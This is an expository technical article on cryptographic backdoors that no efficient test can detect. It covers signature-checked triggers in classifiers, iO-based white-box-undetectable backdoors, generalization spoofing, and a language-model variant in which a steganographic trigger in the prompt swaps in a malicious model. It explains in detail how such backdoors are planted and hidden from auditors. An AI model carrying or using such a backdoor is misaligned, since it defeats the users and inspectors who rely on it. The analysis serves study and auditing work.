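# Undetectable neural-network backdoors built from program obfuscation, and why they are too large to use

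## What an undetectable backdoor is and what obfuscation promises

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted change that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the change. Researchers long planted and hunted backdoors by trial and error, and each hiding method lasted until someone published a better detector. Cryptographers have since used formal definitions and proofs to study whether a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will ever find. One answer uses program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide its inner workings while preserving what it computes. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a supplier who obfuscates neural networks before releasing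 them can hide a backdoor in any of them, even from an inspector who has every weight. The proof assumes that a strong form of obfuscation exists, and it bounds the size of the resulting network only by a polynomial, which can be very large.

The usual illustration, as told in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is a bank that buys a loan-approval model. The bank lacks the computing power or expertise to train a classifier, so it hires an outside supplier, Snoogle. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on records kept out of the training data, finds that it scores well, and starts using it. But Snoogle secretly knows how to change a few bits of any application, for instance the least significant bits of the requested amount, so that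 the classifier always approves it. Snoogle sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test missed the backdoor because applications with exactly those changes practically never appear in ordinary data.

### Testing a model and reading its weights

Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces honest training and returns a working model and a secret backdoor key. Activate takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the model gives a different answer. The alteration is the trigger, and in the bank's case Activate is the profile-cleaning service.

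What it means for nobody to notice rests on a notion from cryptography, computational indistinguishability. Take two random processes, P and Q, that each produce strings. Give an algorithm A one string without revealing where it came from, and let A output 0 or 1. The processes are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient A satisfies

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

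The security parameter λ is a number that the designer of a cryptographic scheme chooses to set how hard the scheme is to break. Raising λ increases the computation needed to run the scheme and, if the underlying assumptions hold, increases the computation needed to attack it far more. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ. We write negl(λ) for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ, such as 2<sup>−λ</sup> but not λ<sup>−10</sup>.

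Indistinguishable processes can still be very different. For example, a pseudorandom generator (PRG) is a public function that stretches a random seed into a longer string. If the seed has λ bits and the output has 2λ bits, the PRG can produce at most 2<sup>λ</sup> of the 2<sup>2λ</sup> strings of that length. With λ = 128, a truly random string therefore has at most one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of being a string the PRG can produce. Yet nobody can efficiently tell the PRG's outputs from truly random strings.

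Training is also random, since it usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Honest training therefore yields a distribution over models, and so does Backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish a model drawn from one distribution from a model drawn from the other. It is black-box undetectable if it escapes every efficient test that only submits inputs to the model and reads its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it escapes every efficient test even when the tester has the full architecture and weights. In both cases, the backdoored model can't be noticeably less accurate than an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with what a stated honest training procedure would have produced.

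Snoogle also has a commercial reason to keep customers from learning the trick, since each one ends up with an altered application and could compare it with the original. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not enable anyone to make new ones. The exact definition compares an attacker who has the model and can get many altered inputs from Activate with an attacker who has only the model. The first attacker's chance of producing a new triggered input must be at most negligibly higher than the second's. The definition is comparative because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are small alterations that fool a model even without a backdoor.

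### A trigger that queries cannot find

The simplest backdoor is a password. The model checks the least significant bits of its input. If they spell out the password followed by a desired answer, it gives that answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. Queries almost never reveal the backdoor because a long password is hard to guess. But Kalavasis and colleagues point out that anyone who reads the model can see the check, and that anyone who learns the password, which is written in the model's description, can trigger the backdoor on any input.

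Goldwasser and colleagues start from a subtler variant. They split the input's coordinates into n groups, and the backdoor fires when the parities of the signs in the groups match a secret n-bit string. A randomly chosen secret matches any fixed input with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, but changing the signs of at most n coordinates makes any input match. One more coordinate carries the desired answer. This variant has the same defects as before, because the secret is still stored in the network and a large enough set of triggered inputs also reveals it.

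Digital signatures repair the second defect. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A good scheme resists forgery even by someone who has collected signatures on many messages they chose. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption made in cryptography.

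The backdoored model h̃ treats its input as three pieces: the bulk of the record w, a single bit y, and n bits σ in which a signature fits. Writing h for the original model, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1,

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\[2pt] h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to the value for approval, signs the pair (w, y) with its secret key, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 positions of the input. The theorem holds for any choice of these positions, as long as the input has more than n + 1 positions in total. For the bank, they might be the low-order digits of several numerical fields, where a small change attracts no attention.

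If a tester finds, by queries alone, an input on which h and h̃ disagree, that input must contain a valid signature, because the two models are identical everywhere else. The tester does not have the secret key and so must have forged the signature, which the security of the scheme rules out for any efficient algorithm. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, whatever training procedure produced h. A customer also cannot help a friend by sharing a signature, since it covers w and fails on any other record. In the formal proof, an attacker with no triggered examples generates a fresh pair of keys, puts the new public key into the model, and produces every triggered input that an attacker with examples could have requested.

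Someone who can read the model's weights may be able to detect the backdoor, because the weights contain the public key and the checking procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide them. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Michael Kim, one of the paper's four authors, pictures the check as Python code that does something different when "the evil mechanism" fires. A bank that found such code would know enough to reject the model, but it still could not construct an input that triggers the backdoor. It is less clear how easily the bank would find the check in a large network. When the signature scheme is based on lattice problems, the check is a network only four layers deep, which looks more like something training might have produced, but there is no proof that it would pass as the result of training.

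Attaching the lattice version of this backdoor to a network of depth d gives a network of depth d or 4, whichever is greater, and adds little to a large model. The backdoor also tends to survive further training by the bank. The signature check fails on any input the bank can produce, so with common activation functions the gradient with respect to the check's weights is zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. The backdoor is difficult to hide only from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also built white-box undetectable backdoors for certain networks with one hidden layer, but those backdoors are replicable. They left open whether natural training procedures admit a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

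### The virtual black box

Making the model unreadable would hide the backdoor's check from anyone inspecting it. Cryptographers usually study this problem on Boolean circuits, which are computations written as AND, OR and NOT gates connected by wires. The size of a circuit C, written |C|, is the number of its gates. Any digital computation on a fixed-length input can be written this way, including running a neural network at finite precision.

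The most natural ideal of obfuscation is the "virtual black box", which requires that anything one can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program can also be efficiently computed by querying the program. Such an obfuscator would immediately let Snoogle hide the signature check, provided that its honest competitors obfuscated their models too. The bank would learn no more from the weights than from queries, and queries do not reveal the backdoor.

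In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Their proof relies on the fact that a program can be given to another program as input, while a box that only answers queries cannot. Let α and β be random k-bit strings. Let C be the program that returns β on input α and a string of zeros on everything else. Let D be a program that takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 exactly when the result is β. Let Z be the program that returns zeros on every input.

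Someone who can only query the programs has almost no chance of telling the pair (C, D) from the pair (Z, D), because every query returns zero unless it happens to involve α, one string among 2<sup>k</sup>. Someone who has the code can run the second program on the first, which gives 1 for the pair with C and 0 for the pair with Z. This works however thorough the obfuscation is, because the obfuscated programs must still compute the same functions as the originals. Barak and colleagues then merge C and D into a single program with a selector bit, which the attacker splits again to feed one half to the other.

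Circuits need an extra step, because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length and the obfuscated C may be too long to be an input to D. D is therefore built to output an encryption of α and to perform single gate operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then evaluate C gate by gate without learning α, and use D to check whether the result encrypts β. In the full version of the paper, Barak and colleagues (2010) describe an even stronger failure, in which an attacker can reconstruct a program's original source code from any efficient program that computes the same function, however scrambled.

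The counterexamples are contrived, as their inventors say, and the theorem leaves open whether virtual black-box obfuscation is possible for some useful class of programs. A loan classifier is not obviously a program that leaks its secrets when run on itself. But restricting attention to simple computations does not help much. Under widely believed assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, the impossibility extends to constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, and the simplest kind of artificial neuron is a threshold gate. It also extends to obfuscators that are allowed to get a few answers wrong.

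Barak and colleagues' definition also requires the obfuscated circuit to be at most polynomially larger than the original. They observe that without some limit like this, the problem becomes trivial for circuits, because one could publish the complete list of outputs. This would work if the attacker limited to queries were allowed as much time as it takes to read the list. For a record of 256 bits, the list would have 2<sup>256</sup> entries.

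### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same work proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which the impossibility proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is an efficient randomised procedure that takes a circuit and returns another one computing exactly the same function, larger by at most a polynomial factor. It is secure if, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other.

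A toy version of the bank's problem shows what this amounts to. Suppose the rule is to approve an applicant who has an income (a) and also has either a guarantor (b) or a deposit (c). Here are two circuits for it:

- (a AND a) AND (b OR c)
- (a AND b) OR (a AND c)

Both circuits have three gates, and the first includes a redundant "a AND a" only to match the second in size. They approve the same three of the eight possible inputs. Someone who receives an obfuscated version of one of them can work out the rule by running it on all eight inputs, and can get some idea of the original's size. But they can't identify which circuit the supplier started from any better than by tossing a coin.

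Such an obfuscator would be easy to build if running time did not matter. Nevin (2026), in *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation Are NP-Hard*, repeats the standard argument. Given a circuit C, the obfuscator lists in alphabetical order all circuits of size |C| that compute the same function, and outputs the first. Two equivalent circuits of equal size then produce the same output, so the output does not reveal which one was the input. The output is also no larger than the input, so the definition of iO does not require obfuscated programs to be large. The method is impractical because the search would never finish for a circuit of any interesting size. If efficient obfuscators produce large programs, it is because they have to run in reasonable time. Efficient iO does exist under assumptions that cryptographers regard as well founded.

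iO's guarantee is weaker than a virtual black box, but in one sense it is the best possible. Suppose some other obfuscator hides a secret in C. We can pad C with useless gates until it is as big as that obfuscator's output, then apply iO to both. The two results are indistinguishable, and anyone could compute the second from the other obfuscator's output, so the padded and obfuscated C reveals nothing that the other obfuscator hid. Sahai and Waters showed that a surprising range of cryptography follows from iO, and according to *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016), they suggested that it might become a "central hub" for the field.

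If the bank expected ordinary weights, it would notice at once that an obfuscated network looks different. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore compare a backdoored model with the output of an honest obfuscated pipeline, in which a supplier trains a model by any method and obfuscates it before release, without adding a backdoor. Suppliers have legitimate reasons to do this, since weights can reveal trade secrets and training data, and Snoogle could give the same reasons. Quanta Magazine quoted Or Zamir, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, as saying that an obfuscated program would look like "some long list of crappy lines". That might seem suspicious, but the supplier could still deny having added a backdoor.

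It is not obvious that iO is enough for Snoogle's purpose. The guarantee covers circuits that agree on every input, and a backdoored model disagrees with the clean one on every input that carries a trigger. Changing one row of the toy rule above, so that an applicant with no income but with a guarantor and a deposit gets the loan, creates an input that separates the two circuits, and the guarantee no longer applies. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged that the guarantees of iO "are not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". In a real classifier, however, the separating inputs can be ones that nobody can find without the key. If iO hides everything about a circuit except its function and its size, can it also hide a backdoor, which is a difference in function? And if it can, how large is the size blowup, the size of the obfuscated model divided by the size of the original?

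## The proof that any obfuscated classifier can carry a hidden backdoor

iO can hide a backdoor if the backdoor sits behind a check that, for all anyone can tell, no input can pass. Kalavasis and colleagues build such a check from a pseudorandom generator. In the model that the supplier ships, a secret string passes the check. The proof also considers an imaginary model in which nothing passes it. The imaginary model gives the same answer as the clean model on every input, so iO's guarantee covers those two, and the generator makes the imaginary model indistinguishable from the one the supplier ships.

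### From a network to a circuit and back

The construction applies to a network f that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. The classifier answers yes if that number exceeds one half. The supplier works in five steps:

1. Train f by any method.
2. Convert f into a Boolean circuit C.
3. Add the secret check to C.
4. Obfuscate the resulting circuit with iO.
5. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

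An honest supplier in the obfuscated pipeline does everything except step 3.

Circuits read bits, so the conversion in step 2 cuts off each input number after k binary digits, which changes it by at most 2<sup>−k</sup>. A network is L-Lipschitz if changing every input by at most δ changes the output by at most L·δ. The output of C, read as a binary fraction, is therefore within L/2<sup>k</sup> of the output of f. For L = 1,000 and k = 30, the gap is at most about one millionth. This bound assumes that the circuit does the network's arithmetic without rounding. That is possible with fixed-point weights and ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), because each layer then adds only a fixed number of digits.

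Most of the way back is easy. On bits, AND is the minimum of two numbers, OR is the maximum, and NOT subtracts a number from 1. ReLU neurons can compute all of these, since

$$\max\{a,b\}=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \min\{a,b\}=b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

Each gate thus becomes a few neurons. The hard part is reading the input's binary digits, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and the digits jump. The first binary digit, for example, changes from 0 to 1 between 0.4999 and 0.5. Kalavasis and colleagues use a technique from work on the complexity of gradient descent. The network makes 2n + 1 copies of the input, shifts each one up by a slightly different amount, runs the circuit on every copy and outputs the median answer. Each of the n input coordinates can land too close to a jump in at most one copy, so the network reads the digits correctly in at least n + 1 copies, which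 is a majority. The final network therefore contains 2n + 1 copies of the obfuscated circuit, or 201 for a model with 100 inputs.

### The check and the trigger

The leading k′ digits of each input number, for some k′ smaller than k, carry the content of the record. Call them x<sub>C</sub>. The trigger goes into the remaining digits, which split into a part x<sub>PRG</sub> of λ₁ bits and a part x<sub>S</sub> of λ₂ bits. To plant the backdoor, the supplier draws a random seed s* of λ₁ bits, computes the 2λ₁-bit string PRG(s*), and generates a pair of signature keys, a secret one and a public one, pk. If V is the answer the supplier wants, written in binary, the backdoored circuit is

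$$\tilde C(x)=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(x_{\mathrm{PRG}})=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Verify}(pk,x_C,x_S)=1\\[2pt] C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the supplier writes s* into x<sub>PRG</sub>, signs x<sub>C</sub> with the secret key, and writes the signature into x<sub>S</sub>. The leading digits don't change, so no input number moves by more than 2<sup>−k′</sup>, which is less than a thousandth for k′ = 10. The supplier fixes V when planting the backdoor, so Snoogle could sell approvals with this circuit but could not later force a refusal. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a general form in which the hidden branch can be any second circuit that runs on x<sub>C</sub>.

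The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction. Without it, a customer could read s* in the low-order digits of an altered record and copy it into a friend's record. Kalavasis and colleagues say obfuscation is essential for non-replicability because a reader of the bare network would see the secret signing key. That seems to be a mistake, since their circuit contains only the public key, which can't be used to sign anything. A "new" triggered input must also be defined as one that differs somewhere in the k digits the circuit reads, because changing only later digits gives a different number that still carries the trigger.

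describes a bare signature check as easy to find by reading the weights. But iO cannot hide a signature check on its own, at least not by a direct appeal to its definition. Valid signatures always exist, so a circuit with the check and a circuit without it disagree on some inputs. The generator's part of the check gets around this, because a string that no seed produces can stand in for PRG(s*) without anyone noticing.

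Kalavasis and colleagues explain why they use a generator by describing a construction that fails without one. The supplier builds a logical formula into the model, and the backdoor opens for anyone who supplies values that make the formula true. The backdoor can be used only if such values exist, and deciding whether they exist is believed to be hard. But that belief only rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every formula. For any particular formula with a solution, a trivial test with that solution written into it can detect the backdoor by trying the solution. Undetectability needs instances that are hard when drawn at random, and a secure generator supplies them.

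### Why no efficient test finds it

The loan rule from the previous section, which approves an applicant who has an income (a) and also a guarantor (b) or a deposit (c), is small enough to show the whole argument. Give it three more input bits for a seed, and leave the signature out. A toy generator stretches three bits into six:

| Seed | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
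| Output | 010110 | 110001 | 001011 | 111010 | 100101 | 011100 | 101111 | 000010 |

The supplier picks the seed 101 and adds a check that approves anyone whose three extra bits stretch to 011100. The clean rule refuses five of the eight combinations of a, b and c. The backdoored rule approves those five when the extra bits are 101, so the two rules disagree on five of the 64 possible inputs. The iO guarantee does not apply to them because it covers only programs that agree on every input.

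The next step replaces 011100 in the check with the result of six coin tosses, say 110110. No seed produces that string, so the check never fires and the rule agrees with the clean rule on all 64 inputs. If the two rules have the same number of gates, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. The generator produces only 8 of the 64 six-bit strings, so the probability that coin tosses give a check that never fires is 7/8.

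The toy example cannot hide a backdoor because a tester can list all eight outputs and see that 011100 is among them and 110110 is not. With λ₁ = 128, the list has 2<sup>128</sup> entries, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine trying 10<sup>18</sup> seeds a second would need about ten trillion years, and the security of the generator rules out any efficient shortcut. The probability of a dead check also rises from 7/8 to at least 1 − 2<sup>−128</sup>.

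For the general proof, let C<sub>z</sub> be the circuit that outputs V if PRG(x<sub>PRG</sub>) = z and the signature is valid, and outputs C(x) otherwise. The backdoored circuit is C<sub>z</sub> with z = PRG(s*). Let r be a truly random string of 2λ₁ bits. The proof goes from the clean circuit C to C<sub>r</sub>, then to the backdoored circuit.

With probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−λ₁</sup>, no seed produces r, so C and C<sub>r</sub> agree on every input and iO makes their obfuscated forms indistinguishable. The remaining cases add at most 2<sup>−λ₁</sup> to any test's advantage.

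The step from C<sub>r</sub> to the backdoored circuit relies on the generator's security. Suppose an efficient test A could tell the obfuscated forms of these two circuits apart. Given a string z of unknown origin, an attacker could then generate signature keys, build C<sub>z</sub>, obfuscate it, run A on the result and return A's answer. If z is random, A receives the obfuscated circuit with the dead check, and if z came from a seed, A receives the obfuscated backdoored circuit. The attacker would therefore tell the generator's output from random strings exactly as well as A tells the circuits apart. Building and obfuscating C<sub>z</sub> takes only polynomial time, so the attack would be efficient, which contradicts the generator's security.

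Writing ε<sub>iO</sub> and ε<sub>PRG</sub> for the best advantages that efficient tests have against the obfuscator and the generator, the two gaps add up to

$$\left|\Pr[A(iO(C))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(\tilde C))=1]\right|\le \varepsilon_{iO}+2^{-\lambda_1}+\varepsilon_{PRG},$$

and all three terms are negligible. Converting the circuits back into networks does not help the inspector. The conversion is public and efficient, so any test that worked on the networks would also work on the circuits, by converting them first. (The printed proof compares PRG(x<sub>PRG</sub>) with PRG(r) where the argument needs r itself. This must be a slip, since r already has the length of an output.)

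The argument does not depend on the behaviour behind the check, so it uses neither the signature nor the value V. Any other behaviour that fits within the circuit's size could be put behind the same check and would be just as hard to find.

### Room for the backdoor

That proviso matters because iO's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size. C<sub>r</sub> contains all of C, plus gates for the generator, the comparison, the signature check and the choice between two answers. A bigger circuit normally gives a bigger obfuscated program, so an inspector who knew how large an honest model should be could detect the backdoor by counting weights.

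The proof in the appendix does not show that C<sub>r</sub> and C have the same size, although Kalavasis and colleagues include this condition in their definition of iO. It goes straight from the two computing the same function to the conclusion that iO hides the difference. The construction pads only the output, so that the clean answer and the attacker's answer have the same number of bits. The version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference has the same gap.

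To fix this, the honest pipeline adds idle gates to C until it reaches an agreed size, at least that of the backdoored circuit. All the circuits in the proof then have the same number of gates, so the proof works. For a classifier with a constant hidden answer, the number of gates to add depends on the length of the record and the security parameters, but not on the size of the network, so the addition would be small for a large model.

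The repair changes what the theorem is about, though, because the honest supplier has to pad its circuit, which leaves room for a backdoor that only a dishonest competitor would use. An honest firm might have its own reason to pad circuits to a standard size, since a network's size can be a trade secret. If honest firms did not pad, a dishonest one could still try to compute the same function with fewer gates and use the gates it saved for the check. Compiled circuits probably leave some room for such savings, and the proof would cover a backdoored circuit of exactly the same size as the honest one.

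### What the theorem states

Theorem 4.2 of Kalavasis and colleagues puts the pieces together. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which is enough for both the generator and the signatures, and that an efficient iO exists for circuits of polynomial size. Take any trained L-Lipschitz network with outputs between 0 and 1, and any target answer c. For every ε > 0 there is a setting of the parameters for which

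- planting the backdoor takes time polynomial in n, the size of C, the security parameters, log L and log(1/ε);
- the backdoored network is white-box undetectable, compared with the same network after honest obfuscation;
- the backdoor is non-replicable;
- activating it moves no input number by more than ε, and the network's output then lies within ε of c.

The iO assumption allows a running time that is any polynomial in the number of gates and λ, and so does the theorem. L enters only through its logarithm, so the theorem covers even a very steep network if a few more digits of precision are used. The construction achieves both white-box undetectability and non-replicability, which Goldwasser and colleagues had only in separate constructions. It works for every training method, but only if obfuscation follows the training. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that white-box undetectability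 could hold for arbitrary training procedures without some restriction.

The paper's parameters are wasteful because they give every input number enough spare bits to hold the entire trigger. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 128 and ε of about a thousandth, k′ = 10 and k = 266 bits per number, while an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant bits. The proof doesn't require this, since the 256-bit trigger can be spread over the whole record. A model with 100 inputs then needs three spare bits in each, and the accuracy of the conversion determines how large k must be.

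The proof of the last item on the list also needs a repair. The accuracy guarantee for turning a circuit into a network assumes that inputs within 2<sup>−k</sup> of each other get nearly the same output. The clean circuit inherits this property from f, but the backdoored circuit lacks it next to a triggered input, where changing one digit of the signature switches the answer from c back to the clean one. The attack still works, though the proof does not explain why. Activation produces numbers with exactly k digits, and the network shifts its copies upwards by at most half of 2<sup>−k</sup>, which leaves those digits unchanged. Every copy except the unshifted one therefore yields the full trigger, and the median is c. Undetectability still holds because it requires only that the conversion be efficient.

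### Whether honest suppliers would obfuscate

The most common objection to the theorem is that the honest models it compares with the backdoored one must also contain obfuscated circuits. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise it in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They call these models "more contrived and less natural" than the ones in their own construction, which uses no obfuscation, and they consider the scheme far from practical. The theorem needs some baseline, because nobody can test for backdoors without knowing what honest models look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues had a natural baseline, since an honest supplier of those small networks draws the weights from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained deep networks,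 so Kalavasis and colleagues get a baseline by adding an obfuscation step to honest training, which makes every model unreadable.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that firms would obfuscate their models anyway, to protect their trade secrets and training data. Many companies already keep the weights of their best language models private and answer queries instead. With obfuscation, these companies could hand over the model without revealing their secrets, and save the cost of running it for customers. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this with Microsoft Office, which customers receive as compiled code without the source.

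The comparison with Office shows that buyers accept software they cannot read, so an unreadable model need not look suspicious. The rest of the defence is weaker. The claim that an obfuscated model reveals no more than queries do would hold for a virtual black box, but iO guarantees less. It may well protect trade secrets in practice, but there is no proof that it does. Obfuscation also does not stop attacks on training data that work through queries, such as testing whether a given person's record was in the training set. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this and point to other protections, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model.

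A firm that wants to protect its weights can also keep them on its own servers, which is much cheaper. Its customers then have only query access, and the signature backdoor of 2022 already escapes every efficient test that uses queries. The theorem matters for a supplier who hands over the weights in obfuscated form. That will happen only if buyers accept obfuscated models, and a bank can instead insist on the weights as training left them, which rules out any obfuscated network, with or without a backdoor. Compiled code gives no direct support here either, because it is obfuscated only in a loose sense and the proof does not extend to it. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave open whether heuristic obfuscation, or some cryptographic tool weaker than iO, could achieve the same result.

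The theorem gives a bank that wants to audit its models a reason to refuse obfuscated ones. It does not show that a bank cannot audit a model it receives as ordinary weights.

### Faking accuracy with the same tools

Three years earlier, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021), in *Spoofing Generalization*, had used iO and signatures to hide a much larger flaw than a backdoor. In their scenario, a dishonest supplier releases a model that is right on its training data and no better than chance on everything else. In one example, a pharmaceutical company publishes a large study of two drugs, along with a model that recommends one of them for each patient. The model fits the study perfectly, and doctors cannot easily run another study to check it.

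Moitra and colleagues define a learning algorithm that receives labelled samples of a function f and returns a model that gets every sample right. Half of the time the model is also right on all other inputs, and half of the time it is right on only half of the inputs. The algorithm "strongly spoofs" f if no efficient test, given the samples and the model's full code, can distinguish the two kinds of model with accuracy above 2/3. They prove that strong spoofing is possible if iO exists and if there is a unique signature scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature.

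They design the inputs so that each contains signatures, and so that practically every valid input outside the training set contains a signature that appears nowhere in the samples. They must then show that nobody can tell how an obfuscated program behaves on inputs with an unfamiliar signature. Suppose a test could distinguish the obfuscated forms of two programs, P₀ and P₁, that differ only on inputs containing the signature of some message. One could then build a program that behaves like P₁ if the input contains this signature and the signature's i-th bit is 1, and like P₀ otherwise. Since the message has only one valid signature, this program computes the same function as P₁ if the i-th bit is 1 and as P₀ if it is 0, so the test can be used to find the bit. Repeating this for every i recovers the whole signature, which amounts to a forgery. If a message had several valid signatures,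 the program could behave like P₁ for some and like P₀ for others, and the argument would fail.

Kalavasis and colleagues distinguish their backdoor from the spoofed model of Moitra and colleagues by how many inputs the hidden change affects. The spoofed model is wrong on about half of all inputs, so a handful of fresh labelled examples would expose it. Moitra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that valid inputs are easy to check but hard to generate. That assumption fails for a bank, which receives new applications every day. The backdoor would stay hidden however much fresh data the bank used, because records without the trigger practically never pass its check.

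The objection that the honest models are unnatural also applies to spoofing, because the accurate model in the comparison is itself an obfuscated program and real patient records do not contain digital signatures. However, Moitra and colleagues state the size condition more carefully. Their definition of iO covers only programs that have the same length and run for the same number of steps on every input.

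Researchers have proposed formulas that bound a network's error on new data from its weights alone, for example from the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices (the spectral norm measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector). Moitra and colleagues conclude that if strong spoofing is possible, every efficiently computable formula of this kind must sometimes fail to separate networks that generalize from those that do not, even when no supplier is dishonest. They also prove a weaker result that needs no cryptographic assumption. For any fixed exponent c, a supplier given a polynomial running time longer than n<sup>c</sup> can produce spoofed models that defeat every test running in time n<sup>c</sup>, for infinitely many input lengths n.

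## The version for language models, and the defences against both versions

The trigger in a classifier sits in the low-order digits of the input numbers, and text has no such digits. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swapping one token for another changes the visible text. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore hide the trigger in the wording of the prompt. They borrow the idea from steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another.

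### A trigger written in words

Let k be the number of tokens that the model reads at once, with empty tokens filling up shorter prompts. Hiding a message takes an encoder σ and a decoder σ<sup>−1</sup>, which together make up a steganographic function. The encoder takes a prompt x and a secret message m of M bits, and returns an altered prompt that is also k tokens long. The decoder turns any prompt into M bits. For every x and m, it must recover the message from the altered prompt:

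$$\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(x,m))=m.$$

The paper's example is a code that hides a message in the spelling of words. A dictionary pairs each word with a common typo. The correct spelling stands for 0 and the typo for 1. Someone with the dictionary can read the message, but a casual reader notices only the typos.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a steganographic function σ exists but do not construct one. Their definition requires only that σ<sup>−1</sup> recovers the message m, not that the altered prompt keeps the original's meaning, so a function that discards the prompt and encodes m directly as tokens would satisfy it. A function that preserves meaning cannot work for every prompt unless it adds text, because a prompt like "What time is it?" is too short to hold 128 secret bits.

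The typo code would also be conspicuous. A 128-bit seed would take up 128 words, and since about half of its bits are ones, about 64 of those words would contain a typo. A better code puts the seed in the positions of the typos. There are more than 2<sup>128</sup> ways to choose 19 words out of 1,000, so 19 typos in a 1,000-word prompt are enough.

Whether the trigger needs disguising depends on who reads the prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a student who uses a backdoored assistant to alter academic records, and a customer who uses one to manipulate ticket prices. These attackers write the whole prompt themselves, so they need a disguise only if someone checks the logs.

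### Two models in one circuit

The supplier starts with an honest language model f and a malicious version f̂, and converts them into Boolean circuits C and Ĉ. The released circuit contains both, along with the decoder σ<sup>−1</sup> and the check from the classifier construction without its signature:

$$\tilde C(t)=\begin{cases}\hat C(t) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(\sigma^{-1}(t))=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)\\[2pt] C(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

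To activate the backdoor, the attacker sends σ(t, s\*) instead of t. An ordinary prompt also decodes to some string of bits, but that string practically never passes the check, so the model then behaves like f.

Converting between networks and circuits is easier with text. Each token becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Because the input already consists of bits, the construction does not need the classifier's 2n + 1 copies of the circuit.

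The size of the hidden branch is a bigger problem. In the classifier, the hidden branch returns a fixed answer and adds few gates, but here it is a second complete language model. The equal-size rule requires the honest supplier to pad C to match. If f and f̂ are equally large and share nothing, this padding roughly doubles the size of the honest model before obfuscation begins and leaves about half of its gates idle. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a supplier to do that. Kalavasis and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

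The two models could share most of their gates, though. Kalavasis and colleagues describe f̂ as a modified version of f, and if it differs only by a small correction to some of the weights, the circuit can compute the common part once. The supplier could also use f for both branches and have the trigger insert a hidden instruction into the prompt. That would add only the gates for the decoder, the check and the insertion, but it would limit the attacker to behaviour that an instruction can make f produce.

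Theorem 4.9 of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes one-way functions, an efficient iO for circuits of polynomial size, and a steganographic function. For any trained language model f and any malicious model f̂, it then provides a backdoor such that

- planting it takes time polynomial in the length of the input, the sizes of C and Ĉ, the size of the vocabulary and the security parameters;
- the backdoored model is white-box undetectable, compared with the honest obfuscation of f;
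- on every triggered prompt, the backdoored model gives exactly the output of f̂.

The proof takes a few lines because the argument for classifiers already allowed any behaviour after the check passes. It also requires σ<sup>−1</sup> to be efficiently computable, since the decoder becomes part of the circuit. This condition is missing from the theorem.

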